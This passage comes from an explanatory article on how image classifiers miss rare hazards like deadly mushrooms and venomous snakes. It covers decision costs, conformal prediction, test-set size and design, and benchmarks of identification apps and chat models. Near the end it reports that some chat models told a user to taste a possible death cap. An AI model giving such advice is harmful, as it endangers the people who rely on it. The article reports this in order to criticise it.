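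Better features can reduce the need for this trade. Wang, Li and colleagues, who won SnakeCLEF 2024, trained a network with one branch for all species, one for venomous species and one for harmless species (*Multibranch Co-training to Mine Venomous Feature Representation*, 2024). The all-species branch also had to produce a number used to choose between the other two, so it had to learn what separates venomous snakes from harmless ones. The network needed the other two branches only during training. The contest score rose from 81.06 to 84.45, and accuracy from 67.11 to 70.64 per cent. Small differences in how the team processed the test pictures may account for part of the gain, and the score does not show how many fewer venomous snakes the network missed.

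### Declining to name the species

The same calculation can include abstention as a third answer with its own loss. Suppose that sending the user to an expert counts as a loss of 0.2, on the scale where a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed hazard as 100. "Edible" then has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a deadly species is below 0.2 per cent, "poisonous" when it is above 80 per cent, and abstaining when it is in between. The blurred photograph would go to an expert at 67, 9 or 2 per cent, and would still be labelled "edible" only if two wrong priors were combined.

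Developers often have a classifier abstain when its confidence in the leading label is low. This rule works poorly for hazards because it accepts a label of "edible" at 91 per cent confidence, even though the other 9 per cent may be the chance that the species is poisonous. It can also send experts pictures that pose no danger, such as one that could show any of six edible species.

One of FungiCLEF's 2023 rankings used penalties for a different kind of abstention, answering "unknown" when a species is not on the list. The penalty was 0.1 for answering "unknown" when the species was on the list, 1 for confusing two listed species, and 10 for giving a listed name to an unlisted species. These penalties suit biologists who want to find new species. They don't depend on whether a species is poisonous, so a forager's tool would need different ones.

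### Lists that come with a guarantee

A program can also return a list of possible species. Conformal prediction builds such lists so that they contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. The developer sets aside labelled calibration photographs, which are not used in training, and calculates an error score for the true species in each one (for example, 1 minus the probability that the model gave it). For a target of 90 per cent, the cut-off is roughly the score that 90 per cent of these photographs are at or below. Given a new photograph, the program lists every species whose score is at or below the cut-off.

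The guarantee holds even for a bad model, which simply produces longer lists. It does require new photographs to resemble the calibration ones, and it is an average over all of them:

overall coverage = sum over all species y of P(y) × (coverage of y).

Coverage of species y is the share of photographs of y for which the program's list includes y. Average coverage, like overall accuracy, can be high even if the program never lists a rare deadly species.

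Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, show how far this goes with real data. They built lists with a target of 90 per cent for Pl@ntNet-300K, which has photographs of 1,081 plant species:

| How the cut-off works | Average number of species listed | Species missing from at least half of their own lists |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
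| One cut-off, with scores adjusted for class frequency | 2.57 | 180 |
| A separate cut-off for each species | 780 | 0 |

Separate cut-offs guarantee 90 per cent coverage for every species, but a list of 780 plants is useless. The lists grow because each cut-off uses only that species' own calibration photographs. With n calibration photographs, the chance that the next one will score worse than all of them is up to 1 in n + 1. The method allows for this, so a 90 per cent guarantee needs at least 9 photographs. A species with fewer gets no cut-off and appears on every list. A 95 per cent guarantee needs 19 photographs, and a 99 per cent guarantee needs 99.

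A deadly mushroom species with 8 calibration photographs would therefore appear on the list for every uploaded photograph. The guarantee would hold, but the species' appearance on the list would not help identify the mushroom in the picture.

The adjusted scores in the middle row are each species' probability divided by its share of the training data, as in full logit adjustment. Ding and colleagues proved that, if the probabilities are accurate, these scores give the highest average coverage for any given list length, counting each species equally. They also mixed the separate cut-offs with the common one, and giving the common cut-off a weight of 1 per cent shortened the average list from 780 species to 7.6. Mixing lowers the guaranteed overall coverage to 80 per cent, although the coverage measured in their tests stayed close to 90 per cent.

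For hazards, the most useful version multiplies each adjusted score by a weight for how much the species matters. Ding and colleagues gave extra weight to 33 at-risk plants. The lists produced for those plants then included the correct species more often, while lists overall became slightly longer on average and coverage of other species hardly changed. A developer could weight deadly species instead, though Ding and colleagues did not test this.

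None of these adjusted scores guarantees anything for rare species, even on average. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, guarantee coverage averaged over species by giving each species' calibration photographs the same total weight when setting the cut-off. On a version of the plant data with 330 species and a target of 95 per cent, their lists averaged 4.4 species, compared with 263 for separate cut-offs. But a deadly species can still have very poor coverage even when the average meets the target.

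Their method also works with groups of species, so as a practical compromise, a developer could pool the calibration photographs of all deadly mushrooms and require 95 per cent coverage for that group alone. With 100 photographs in the pool, the method would aim to cover 96 per cent of them, to allow for chance. If the program then warned whenever a deadly species appeared on the list, it would warn about at least 95 per cent of the deadly mushrooms that users upload, on average, provided their photographs resembled those in the pool. The program could still usually miss a rare deadly species if it caught enough of the common ones.

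### When the hazard is not on the label list

Every method so far needs the hazardous species to have a label. Without one, the model gives the species no probability, so its expected harm is zero even with a harm weight of 100.

Many dangerous snakes have no label. *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024* (Picek, Hrúz and Durso, 2024) reports that the contest's 1,784 labels covered 44 of the more than 75 medically important venomous snakes in India, 38 of 43 in four Central American countries and 28 of 32 in southern Africa. A program trained on this collection cannot name the remaining Indian species, of which there are more than 30. Among fungi, about 30 per cent of the finds in FungiCLEF's 2023 validation and public test data belonged to species missing from the training data.

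Programs usually try to detect such cases from how widely the model spreads its probabilities. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −(sum over all species y of P(y | x) × log P(y | x)).

Entropy is zero when one species has all the probability and highest when every species has an equal share. Wolf and colleagues' program answered "unknown" when entropy exceeded 2.5 for a find it would otherwise call edible, or 7 for one it would call poisonous. With natural logarithms, these limits equal the entropy of about 12 and 1,100 equally likely species, so the program almost never replaced a poisonous species' name with "unknown". They set the limits so far apart because the contest counted "unknown" as edible. Using both limits lowered the share of misnamed finds from 41.2 to 37.6 per cent and the confusion cost from 0.082 to 0.074.

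Counting "unknown" as edible may simplify a contest, but when a forager's app can't identify a mushroom, it has to tell the user not to eat it. Entropy also fails to flag the most dangerous mushrooms, deadly species that look just like a listed edible one. The model will give a confident answer with low entropy, because nothing in the picture is unusual for the edible species.

A table of known lookalikes would help, and it can be built without photographs. Whenever the program labels a specimen as an edible species, it could show the deadly species that people confuse with it in that region, including any that are missing from the model's training data. But users would see the same warning every time the program gave that label, and they might eventually stop reading it.

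### Whether people would heed the warnings

Suppose 1 item in 100 is hazardous, and a program catches 95 per cent of the hazards and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the harmless items. Among 10,000 items, it catches 95 of the 100 hazards and raises 990 false alarms on the 9,900 harmless items. Only 95 of its 1,085 warnings, about 9 per cent, are correct.

This program is still a good one by the cost rule. If a miss counts as 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, its 5 misses and 990 false alarms add up to 1,490 units of harm, compared with 10,000 for never warning. But the calculation assumes that people act on every warning. Hospital staff who hear too many false alarms from monitors can develop alarm fatigue, responding slowly or not at all, and foragers could easily do the same.

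The best threshold may then be higher than one set only by weighing the harm of each kind of error. A stricter setting might catch only 70 per cent of hazards but raise false alarms for just 1 per cent of harmless items, so that 41 per cent of its warnings are right. If people heeded half of the frequent warnings and nine-tenths of the rarer ones, the cautious setting would protect them from about 48 of the 100 hazards and the stricter one from 63. These rates of heeding are invented, and the SnakeCLEF and FungiCLEF contests can't supply real ones because they scored only the programs' answers.

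A developer can avoid some of this choice by reducing false alarms without raising the threshold. At 95 per cent recall, half of the warnings would be right if the false-alarm rate fell from 10 to about 1 per cent. The share of correct warnings also depends on how common deadly mushrooms are where people use the program. In the woodland from the running example, with 1 deadly mushroom for every 10 edible ones, the original program's warnings would be right about half the time.

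Asking for more evidence may work better than repeating a general warning. Suppose the mushroom in the blurred photograph has a 2 per cent chance of being deadly, and a picture of the dug-up base would show a cup for 90 per cent of deadly specimens and something like a cup for 1 per cent of edible ones. Warning at once has an expected harm of 0.98. If the program asks for the second picture and warns only if it appears to show a cup, the expected harm is 0.2 from misses and 0.01 from false alarms. The request is worth making if it burdens the user less than about three-quarters as much as a false alarm. But if the user leaves the cup in the soil, the program could miss a deadly mushroom.

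There is good evidence that extra information helps the programs. When Wolf and colleagues added the habitat, substrate, location and date to the photographs, the share of misidentified finds fell from 37.8 to 32.9 per cent and the confusion cost fell from 0.068 to 0.051. But the people who supplied those details had already chosen to record them for the Atlas of Danish Fungi, and people foraging for food may be less willing to do so.

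It is less clear how well people check a program's suggestions. The atlas's identification service gives users a list of probable species to compare with reference photographs and descriptions. Ding and colleagues simulated two extreme users of such lists, an expert who always finds the right species if it is listed and a guesser who picks one at random. Short lists worked reasonably well for both, but the very long lists from separate cut-offs worked well only for the expert. Real foragers are probably somewhere in between, though one who already believes a mushroom is edible may do worse than the guesser by choosing the edible name on the list.

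## How to test whether a classifier misses a rare hazard

Overall accuracy can rank a useless model above a useful one. Suppose that of every 10,000 mushroom photographs users send to an app, 10 show a deadly species and the rest show harmless ones. A model that labels every mushroom harmless is 99.9 per cent accurate. A better model might catch 9 of the 10 deadly mushrooms and raise false alarms for 1 per cent of the harmless ones, but those roughly 100 false alarms would lower its accuracy to 99.0 per cent.

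A tester therefore needs the miss rate, the share of hazardous items that the model labels as harmless. It is 100 per cent for the model that never warns and 10 per cent for the other. Mistaking one deadly *Amanita* species for another lowers recall for the first but does not count as a miss. The tester also needs the false-alarm rate, because a model that labels everything deadly has a miss rate of zero.

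### What the usual measures conceal

Class-averaged recall, which is 100 per cent minus the balanced error, helps identify a model that always gives common answers. *CLIBD* (2024) scores a program that always names the most common insect order (a broad group, such as the flies). The program is right for 76 per cent of the test records, but its recall averages only 10 per cent over the ten orders. Overall accuracy and class-averaged recall can also move in opposite directions. In *Digital Taxonomist* (2021), a study of plant photographs, sampling rare species more heavily in training raised the class average slightly but lowered overall accuracy.

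But class-averaged recall can stay high even when a model misses every specimen of one deadly species. The main FungiTastic test set has 2,336 species, so missing one entirely lowers the average by only 0.04 percentage points.

A confusion matrix shows which lookalikes a classifier confuses with the hazard. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the example of a small network trained on 400 photographs each of cats, dogs and automobiles but only 90 of trucks, and tested on 150 of each. Overall accuracy was 50.3 per cent, and class-averaged recall was the same because the test classes were equal in size. The network called 103 of the 150 trucks automobiles, but only 2 automobiles trucks. It confused cats and dogs, which had equal training counts, more evenly, calling 68 cats dogs and 47 dogs cats.

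Confusion matrices can mislead too. If a model mistakes a deadly species for 30 different edible ones, once each, no cell looks alarming, and the tester has to add up the whole row to find the 30 misses. The matrix also reflects the mix of classes in the test. Trucks account for 39 per cent of the "automobile" answers above, but would account for a much smaller share on a road with few trucks. A zero in a cell may only mean that the test had very few photographs of that species.

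### How many photographs a test needs

If a model's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n independent photographs is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of m that makes this chance 5 per cent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. It works equally well for missed mushrooms:

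| Photographs tested, with no misses | Miss rate could still be as high as (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 59 | 5 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 299 | 1 |

If a model misses none of n photographs of deadly mushrooms, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. If the model misses one photograph, it needs about 470 photographs, instead of 299, to bring the limit down to 1 per cent. A model can also pass a small test by luck. One that misses 5 per cent of deadly mushrooms has a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 photographs without a miss.

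Even a small test can show that a tool is bad. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms*, a review of apps for snakebite, tried one identification app on 24 photographs, and the app wrongly called the snake nonvenomous in 10 of them. The app's true miss rate is very unlikely to be below about 20 per cent.

Few rare species have enough photographs to set aside 300 for testing. In *Two-phase training mitigates class imbalance for camera trap image classification with CNNs* (2021), the test set had 6,047 wildebeest but only 58 cheetahs and 57 reedbuck. The main FungiTastic test set averages 21 finds per species, and the DNA-checked test set averages fewer than three. When the technology company Quesma tested chat models on mushrooms in 2026, it used 1,040 photographs of 55 species, or about 19 each. Each photograph set aside for testing is also one fewer for training.

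When there are too few photographs of each deadly species, a tester can pool them, but the result then limits only the average miss rate. Fifteen species with 20 photographs each make 300, and if the model misses none, the upper limit on the average miss rate is 1 per cent. The model could still miss 14 per cent of one species and none of the others, which averages 0.9 per cent. The tester can apply the pooled limit to each species only by assuming that all of them are about equally hard to recognise, and to users only by assuming that they encounter the species in the same proportions as in the test. Neither assumption is safe if one species has a much closer edible lookalike than the rest.

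### Flaws in test sets for rare classes

A few wrong labels can distort the measured miss rate for a small class. In a test set of 100 deadly and 20,000 edible mushrooms, if contributors have labelled 1 edible mushroom in 1,000 as deadly, the "deadly" class includes 20 edible mushrooms. A perfect model would then appear to miss 20 of 120 hazards. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it hides real misses. If 20 of the deadly mushrooms are labelled edible, a model that also classifies them as edible is scored as correct on all 20.

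Volunteers do seem to mistake rarer species for more common ones. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, compared volunteers' labels with an expert's on wildlife photographs from Kenya. Volunteers tended to label the rarer Grévy's zebra as a plains zebra, and the rarer helmeted guineafowl as a vulturine guineafowl, but not the reverse. Having an expert label the test set, as they did, reduces this problem. So does using DNA, as Picek and colleagues did for 2,041 finds.

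Several photographs of one specimen can also make a test easier and make it look larger than it is. The FungiTastic training set has 433,701 photographs of 246,884 finds. If a developer splits such photographs at random, the model may train on one view of a mushroom and be tested on another view of the same mushroom in the same moss. Picek and colleagues avoid this by splitting the finds by year. Hockerts and colleagues kept only the middle picture from each burst in one of their two collections. The sample-size formula also assumes independent photographs. Twenty photographs of five deadly mushrooms provide little more evidence than five photographs would, which puts the upper limit nearer 45 per cent than 14.

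The model may have trained on the test pictures. Picek and colleagues warn that this is hard to rule out when pretraining collections may cover most of the internet. FungiTastic's finds all date from before 2024, so the training data for the models that Quesma tested in 2026 could include some of the photographs with their species names. The safest test uses finds photographed after the model's training ended, although collecting enough of them may take years for a rare species.

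Test photographs may also be easier to classify than the ones users take. Many projects keep a picture only if enough volunteers agree on the species, which removes blurred and partly hidden animals. In the Kenyan collection, requiring a two-thirds majority left at least 700 training photographs of the helmeted guineafowl, while requiring unanimity left 351. Strict agreement therefore discards many pictures of species that people confuse with a lookalike.

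Hockerts and colleagues found that their models were less accurate on pictures that volunteers disagreed about more. About two-thirds of their test pictures were in the easiest of five groups and fewer than 1 per cent in the hardest, so the overall score barely reflects accuracy on hard pictures. Someone testing a mushroom classifier could collect the photographs that users send, have someone examine the whole mushroom, and report results for blurred photographs separately.

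### Experiments that separate the causes

A high miss rate does not reveal whether the cause is a skewed prior, poor features, a decision rule that ignores harm, or a photograph without the needed evidence. To find out, a tester can change one thing at a time for a single lookalike pair:

| Experiment | Result | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with equal counts | Mistakes go from one-sided to about equal in both directions | Skewed prior |
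| Correct the prior without retraining | Far fewer misses, few new false alarms | Skewed prior |
| Correct the prior without retraining | Many new false alarms for each miss avoided | Poor features or missing evidence |
| Compare stated probabilities with outcomes | The probabilities are accurate, but the program still answers "edible" | Decision rule |
| Fit a simple classifier to the frozen features | It separates the pair | Good features, with a fault in a later step |
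| Fit a simple classifier to the frozen features | It fails as well | Poor features or missing evidence |
| Show experts the same photograph | They cannot name the species | Missing evidence |

Hockerts and colleagues came close to running the retraining experiment. They trained some networks on 700 photographs of each of 17 species, and others on all the available photographs, in which the rarest species had 2 to 4 per cent as many as the impala. The networks trained on equal counts confused the two zebras at similar rates in both directions, and likewise the two guineafowl. Those trained on unequal counts mostly mistook the rarer species for the more common one, as the volunteers had. This is good evidence that class frequencies cause one-sided mistakes, although the unbalanced sets were also larger, by 41,000 to 118,000 pictures, so class frequency was not the only difference. The two-way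 confusion that remained with equal counts must have another cause.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, tried something similar with LLaVA. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about bird species ranged from about 30 per cent for some species to nearly 90 per cent for others. After further training with equal numbers of each species, it did well on all of them, so the birds were evidently not too hard to learn. But the extra training both evened out the counts and taught the model about the birds, so we can't tell from this result whether the low scores came from a skewed prior or from missing knowledge.

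Class size, meaning the number of pictures in a class, only partly explains how well a classifier scores on that class. In *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026), class size accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in scores between classes. That model's training had already given rare classes extra weight, which probably weakened the link.

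**Correcting for a known prior** is a cleaner test because the features stay the same. For example, a model tested on 300 photographs of each species might miss 120 deadly mushrooms and raise 3 false alarms. If the correction leaves 15 misses and 12 false alarms, the model could already tell the species apart. If it leaves 60 misses and 150 false alarms, the correction has mostly exchanged misses for false alarms.

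In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) studied models that identify cell types from gene activity. Over 162 training runs, they compared ordinary training with five methods meant to help rare classes. Logit adjustment, built into the training loss, found more of the rare cells but had the lowest precision of all. A class-weighted loss raised recall by 5.4 points and precision by 3.1, so some of the errors under ordinary training could be avoided without trading precision for recall.

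If correcting the prior reduces misses, the original problem could have been either the prior or the decision rule, because lowering the warning threshold would also reduce misses. To find out which, the tester can collect photographs that the model rates 9 per cent likely to show something deadly. If about 9 per cent of them do, the model's probabilities are right and the developer should change the rule. If 67 per cent do, as in the woodland of the running example, the prior is a likely cause.

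**A simple classifier on frozen features.** The tester trains only a new last layer, called a linear probe, as in the second stage of two-stage training, and uses separate photographs for fitting and testing. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* applied a linear probe to LLaVA. The probe classified 77.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, while the best method of getting an answer from LLaVA itself reached 47.6 per cent. This gap is the evidence for the paper's finding, mentioned earlier, that chat models hold visual information they fail to use. LLaVA's own accuracy was 82.7 per cent on classes that its training data mentioned more than 10,000 times and 3.0 per cent on classes mentioned fewer than 10 times.

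*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about dog breeds, which made up only 0.17 per cent of the examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data. Yu and colleagues found the same gap in newer models on a set of aerial and satellite images. A probe on Qwen3-VL's features scored 96.0 per cent, while the model's own multiple-choice answers scored 71.3 per cent. On photographs of aircraft, the answers scored higher, at 92.3 per cent against 55.7 per cent for the probe. The probe had to choose among all the aircraft types while the model chose from a shortlist, so the probe's lower score does not prove that the features were poor.

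Probes can also have an unfair advantage if they learn from more examples than the classifier did. Dong and Zhong's models almost always failed on two cell types with three training examples each. Probes did better on both types in all three models, but they learned from the test cells, 34 of one type and 82 of the other. The features clearly held some useful information, but this doesn't show that any training method could have found it from three examples.

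If a probe fails, the tester can train another on a different network's features for the same photographs. If the second probe succeeds, that would show that the photographs contained the evidence and the original features had lost it. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) ran a similar test by swapping parts of chat models. A better language component raised all scores about equally, but a better image component helped most with fine-grained categories, which suggests that poor image features were part of the problem.

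Experts being compared with a classifier should see exactly what the model saw, without the location or a second view, and should be able to answer "cannot tell". In *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2018) asked people licensed to survey great crested newts to sort and name pictures of newts. All of them identified the native species, but they agreed poorly overall, and some were reluctant to commit to an answer. In *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018*, Goëau, Bonnet and Joly (2025) compared plant experts with programs on the same images because a picture holds only part of the information a botanist would use.

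Sometimes even an expert could not identify the species from a photograph. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017) notes that certain species may be identifiable only by genetics or dissection. In the snake benchmark described earlier, the program did worst on North American ratsnakes, a group that biologists divide into species largely by molecular evidence. But poor photographs can still be informative. *Crowdsourcing snake identification with online communities of professional herpetologists* found that photo quality had a relatively small effect on how accurately people identified snakes.

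The correct name should come from DNA or the whole specimen, because the experts may agree and still be wrong if they share the model's bias toward the common species. The tester can then show the same experts a second photograph, of the mushroom's base. If they recognise the deadly species only then, the first photograph lacked the evidence needed to identify it.

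## Evidence from mushroom, plant and snake identification

Poison centres receive photographs of mushrooms that people have eaten or handled, which make a realistic test for identification apps. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) tested three phone apps on photographs of 78 specimens. People had sent the photographs to the Victorian Poisons Information Centre and the Royal Botanic Gardens Victoria, in Australia, in 2020 and 2021. Three researchers separately ran the photographs through each app, and an expert mycologist confirmed the species.

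| App | All specimens named correctly (%) | Poisonous species named correctly (%) | Death caps named correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49 | 44 | 60 |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35 | 30 | 67 |
| iNaturalist | 35 | 40 | 27 |

These figures are very imprecise. For poisonous species, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are 0 to 95 per cent for Picture Mushroom, 1 to 58 per cent for Mushroom Identificator and 0 to 84 per cent for iNaturalist, so the test cannot show which app is best. The percentages count only correct names, so not all the remaining answers are missed hazards. The researchers concluded that the apps were not reliable enough to rule out a poisonous mushroom.

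Two of the apps recognised death caps much more often than poisonous mushrooms in general. Unequal training data would produce this pattern, since the death cap is the best-known deadly mushroom and probably one of the most photographed. iNaturalist showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because it often gives a genus when its confidence in the species is low.

Some apps also had short lists of labels. *Automatic Fungi Recognition* reports how many species three popular apps could recognise in October 2021: 900 for Mushroom Identificator, 530 for Mushroomizer and 210 for Mushrooms App. The main part of FungiTastic, the mostly Danish collection described earlier, has 4,507 species, so an app with 210 labels can only give most of them a wrong name or no name.

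According to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times article *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, a larger comparison in the journal *npj Science of Food* tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. The article adds that accuracy drops sharply when undergrowth hides part of the mushroom, the light is poor, the picker has already cleaned the mushroom, or it is still a young button. In all these cases the photograph lacks evidence. But the 12 tools were presumably given the same photographs, so the gap between the best and the worst must come from the tools.

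### Plants and snakes

Apps do better on plants, at least with good pictures. Botany One's *Plant ID apps can match expert botanists at species recognition* (2024) describes a test of the free app Flora Incognita on 842 photographs that botanists had already identified. Specialists judged the app definitely right on 819 photographs (97.3 per cent) and definitely wrong on eight, and could not settle 14 others. The reported accuracy of 98.8 per cent seems to count those 14 as correct.

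The same app, Flora Incognita, did much worse in Canada. In *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, it correctly identified 79.2 per cent of plants from Alberta, and iNaturalist identified 66.5 per cent. Both fell short of the range for human experts. Most of the species Flora Incognita did worst on were grasses and similar plants, which are hard to tell apart. For the seven species missing from its training data, it still got the genus right in 61.5 per cent of pictures. The right genus might be enough to put someone off eating a poisonous plant, unless the genus also includes edible species.

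An Irish test comes closer to measuring how much the picture itself matters. For *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* (2023), Campbell, Peacock and Bacon photographed 38 species of wild plants with an ordinary phone and ran 280 pictures of flowers and 280 of leaves through six apps. The best app, Plant Net, correctly identified 88 per cent of the flowers and 80 per cent of the leaves. From flowers to leaves, Plant Snap's score fell from 36 to 17 per cent and Seek's from 52 to 23. The average across the six apps was 55 per cent for flowers and 43 for leaves. The species were the same, so much of this drop comes from what the photograph showed, although the apps may also have been trained on fewer pictures of leaves than of flowers.

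iNaturalist scored only 4 per cent on flowers and 7 per cent on leaves in that test because it often preferred to name a genus. The scoring treated this caution as failure. None of the three plant tests was designed around poisonous species, so they are weak evidence about missed hazards. Campbell and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that an app is right when the plant may be toxic.

Most of the evidence on snakes is also about naming species. One exception is the small test of a snakebite app mentioned in the previous section, in which the app often mistook venomous snakes for nonvenomous ones. Some harmless snakes have evolved to look like venomous ones. A program can mistake a mimic for the venomous species it resembles, or the reverse, depending partly on which has more training pictures. Human experts also mixed up some of the lookalike pairs in the North American benchmark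 described earlier.

### Chat models forced to name a mushroom

The technology company Quesma ran the most informative recent test of chat models in September 2026. It used 1,040 photographs of 55 species from FungiTastic, usually 20 per species. Thirty-six of the species were edible and came from Poland's official list of mushrooms that people may sell, and the other 19 came from a list of deadly species. The yellow knight was on both lists because some countries consider it edible and others deadly, and Quesma counted it as deadly. The models had to reply with only the Latin names of the five most likely species, so they could not add a warning.

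A follow-up by Quesma added newer models and gave these results for the ones behind popular chat services, along with one cheap alternative, GLM-5.3 Flash:

| Model | Cost of the whole test (US$) | First name correct (%) | Correct name among five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 4.15 | 65 | 85 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 18.94 | 54 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 12.88 | 51 | 70 |
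| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.24 | 47 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 8.00 | 44 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 5.27 | 42 | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 4.82 | 35 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 1.53 | 32 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.78 | 30 | 49 |

The ranking does not follow general ability. GPT-6 Astra is much stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash at mathematics and puzzles. Quesma suggests that knowledge may matter more than intelligence for this kind of task, which fits the earlier finding that accuracy on a class depends on how many examples of it the training data contained.

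In the first round, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash misidentified about 12 per cent of the poisonous mushrooms as edible species. Qwen3.8 27B, a small model that people can run on their own computers, did so for more than a third. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did well on this measure only because it often gave no answer. Miss rates should therefore be reported with the share of photographs left unanswered.

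Averages over 19 species also hide a great deal. The poisonous set includes the fly agaric, which is hard to mistake for anything else, and ergot, a dark growth on ears of grain that looks nothing like an edible mushroom. Quesma published the combined errors of the models for some of the other species:

| Species | Correct (%) | Given an edible species' name (%) | Given an inedible species' name (%) | Given a poisonous species' name (%) | Edible species named by mistake |
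|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool's funnel (deadly) | 30 | 49 | 4 | 10 | The miller, field mushroom |
| Fatal dapperling (deadly) | 5 | 32 | 14 | 35 | White dapperling, fairy ring champignon |
| Splendid webcap (deadly) | 16 | 27 | 15 | 26 | Chanterelle, American slippery jack |
| Funeral bell (deadly) | 39 | 23 | 13 | 10 | Sheathed woodtuft, velvet shank |
| Death cap (deadly) | 46 | 17 | 11 | 15 | Grisette, ochre brittlegill |
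| Hornbeam bolete (edible) | 9 | 73 | 7 | 3 | Brown birch bolete, penny bun |
| False saffron milkcap (edible) | 29 | 48 | 10 | 3 | Saffron milkcap, chanterelle |
| Parasol mushroom (edible) | 82 | 10 | 1 | 5 | Shaggy parasol, giant puffball |

For the poisonous species, the third column is the rate of missed hazards. The models missed the fool's funnel about half the time and the death cap about one time in six. Many models classified each photograph, but there were only about 20 photographs of each species, so the true rates could differ from these by as much as 20 percentage points. The gap between the fool's funnel and the death cap is probably real, but small differences between the other species may be due to chance.

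The funeral bell and the edible sheathed woodtuft both grow in clusters on wood. *Pilze sammeln mit KI* (2026), from the German technology news site heise online, warned in September that apps and AI sometimes give deadly advice about this pair.

### How much of this is data skew

In the table, the models named the edible hornbeam bolete correctly only 9 per cent of the time, and mostly called it a brown birch bolete or a penny bun. They likewise called the false saffron milkcap a saffron milkcap. In both cases they gave a less familiar mushroom the name of a more famous relative, which would have harmed nobody. The same tendency is dangerous when the less familiar mushroom is a fool's funnel. The models seem to be bad at obscure species in general, some of which are deadly, rather than at poisonous species in particular.

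This pattern could come from a skewed prior, poorly learned features or both. A skewed prior should make the mistakes one-sided, with the models often mistaking hornbeam boletes for birch boletes but rarely the reverse. The test included both of these species, as well as the funeral bell and the sheathed woodtuft, and Quesma has published every answer, so anyone could count the errors in each direction for either pair. The fool's funnel is harder to check because its main edible lookalike, the miller, was not among the 55 species tested.

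Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the wrong species first for 35 per cent of the photographs. The right species was lower on its list of five names for 20 per cent of all the photographs, and a better prior could have moved at least some of these to the top. For the other 15 per cent, the right species was not on the list, so reordering would not have helped. GPT-6 Astra did worse. It listed the wrong species first for 46 per cent of the photographs, with the right species lower on the list for 19 per cent and missing for 27 per cent.

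The makers of these models do not publish their training data, so error rates cannot yet be compared directly with the number of training pictures. A species' record count in FungiTastic only shows how often people in Denmark report it. The deadly species in the table rank roughly as one would expect from their fame, with the death cap at 46 per cent correct and the fatal dapperling at 5 per cent. But 46 per cent is still a poor score for what must be one of the most written-about mushrooms in the world, so a shortage of pictures cannot be the whole explanation.

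Each species had about the same number of photographs, which also penalises models that favour common species. This bias would cause fewer mistakes in real woodland, where brown birch boletes may well outnumber hornbeam boletes, but it would still be dangerous when the mushroom is a fool's funnel.

Quesma also told the models that each photograph came from Denmark. This did not improve the results, although knowing the country helped a lot in the snake study described earlier. One likely reason is that the main edible lookalikes, such as the miller and the sheathed woodtuft, also grow in Denmark. The hint should have ruled out the American slippery jack and the eastern destroying angel, two North American species that appear among the wrong answers, but these answers may have been too few to matter. Chat models may also be worse at using a location than a program that multiplies its probabilities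 by a range map.

### When one photograph is not enough

Quesma raises a rival explanation, that even an expert may not be able to identify a mushroom from a single photograph. It quotes a Californian fungus project on iNaturalist that asks for at least three pictures of every find, showing the mushroom where it grew, the cap, and the stem with the gills.

One death cap in the follow-up test was photographed from above, so neither its ring nor its cup was visible. Of nine answers, one ranked the death cap first, two gave only the brittlegill genus, and six suggested an edible brittlegill. All nine told the user not to eat the mushroom, but two also suggested tasting a tiny piece and spitting it out. This is a normal way to tell brittlegills apart, but bad advice for someone who may be holding a death cap.

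Missing evidence cannot account for most of the weaker models' errors. GPT-5.6 Luna named 30 per cent of the photographs correctly and Gemini 3.8 Flash named 65 per cent of the same photographs correctly, so Gemini was right where Luna was wrong on at least 35 per cent of them. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain much of this difference, because there are thousands of species to choose from, but some of the photographs may have been in Gemini's training data with their labels.

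The reason even Gemini got the remaining 35 per cent of photographs wrong is much less clear. Some may be impossible to identify, and others may show a feature that no current model has learned. Asking mycologists to identify the mushrooms in them would distinguish the two cases.

### Free answers and their warnings

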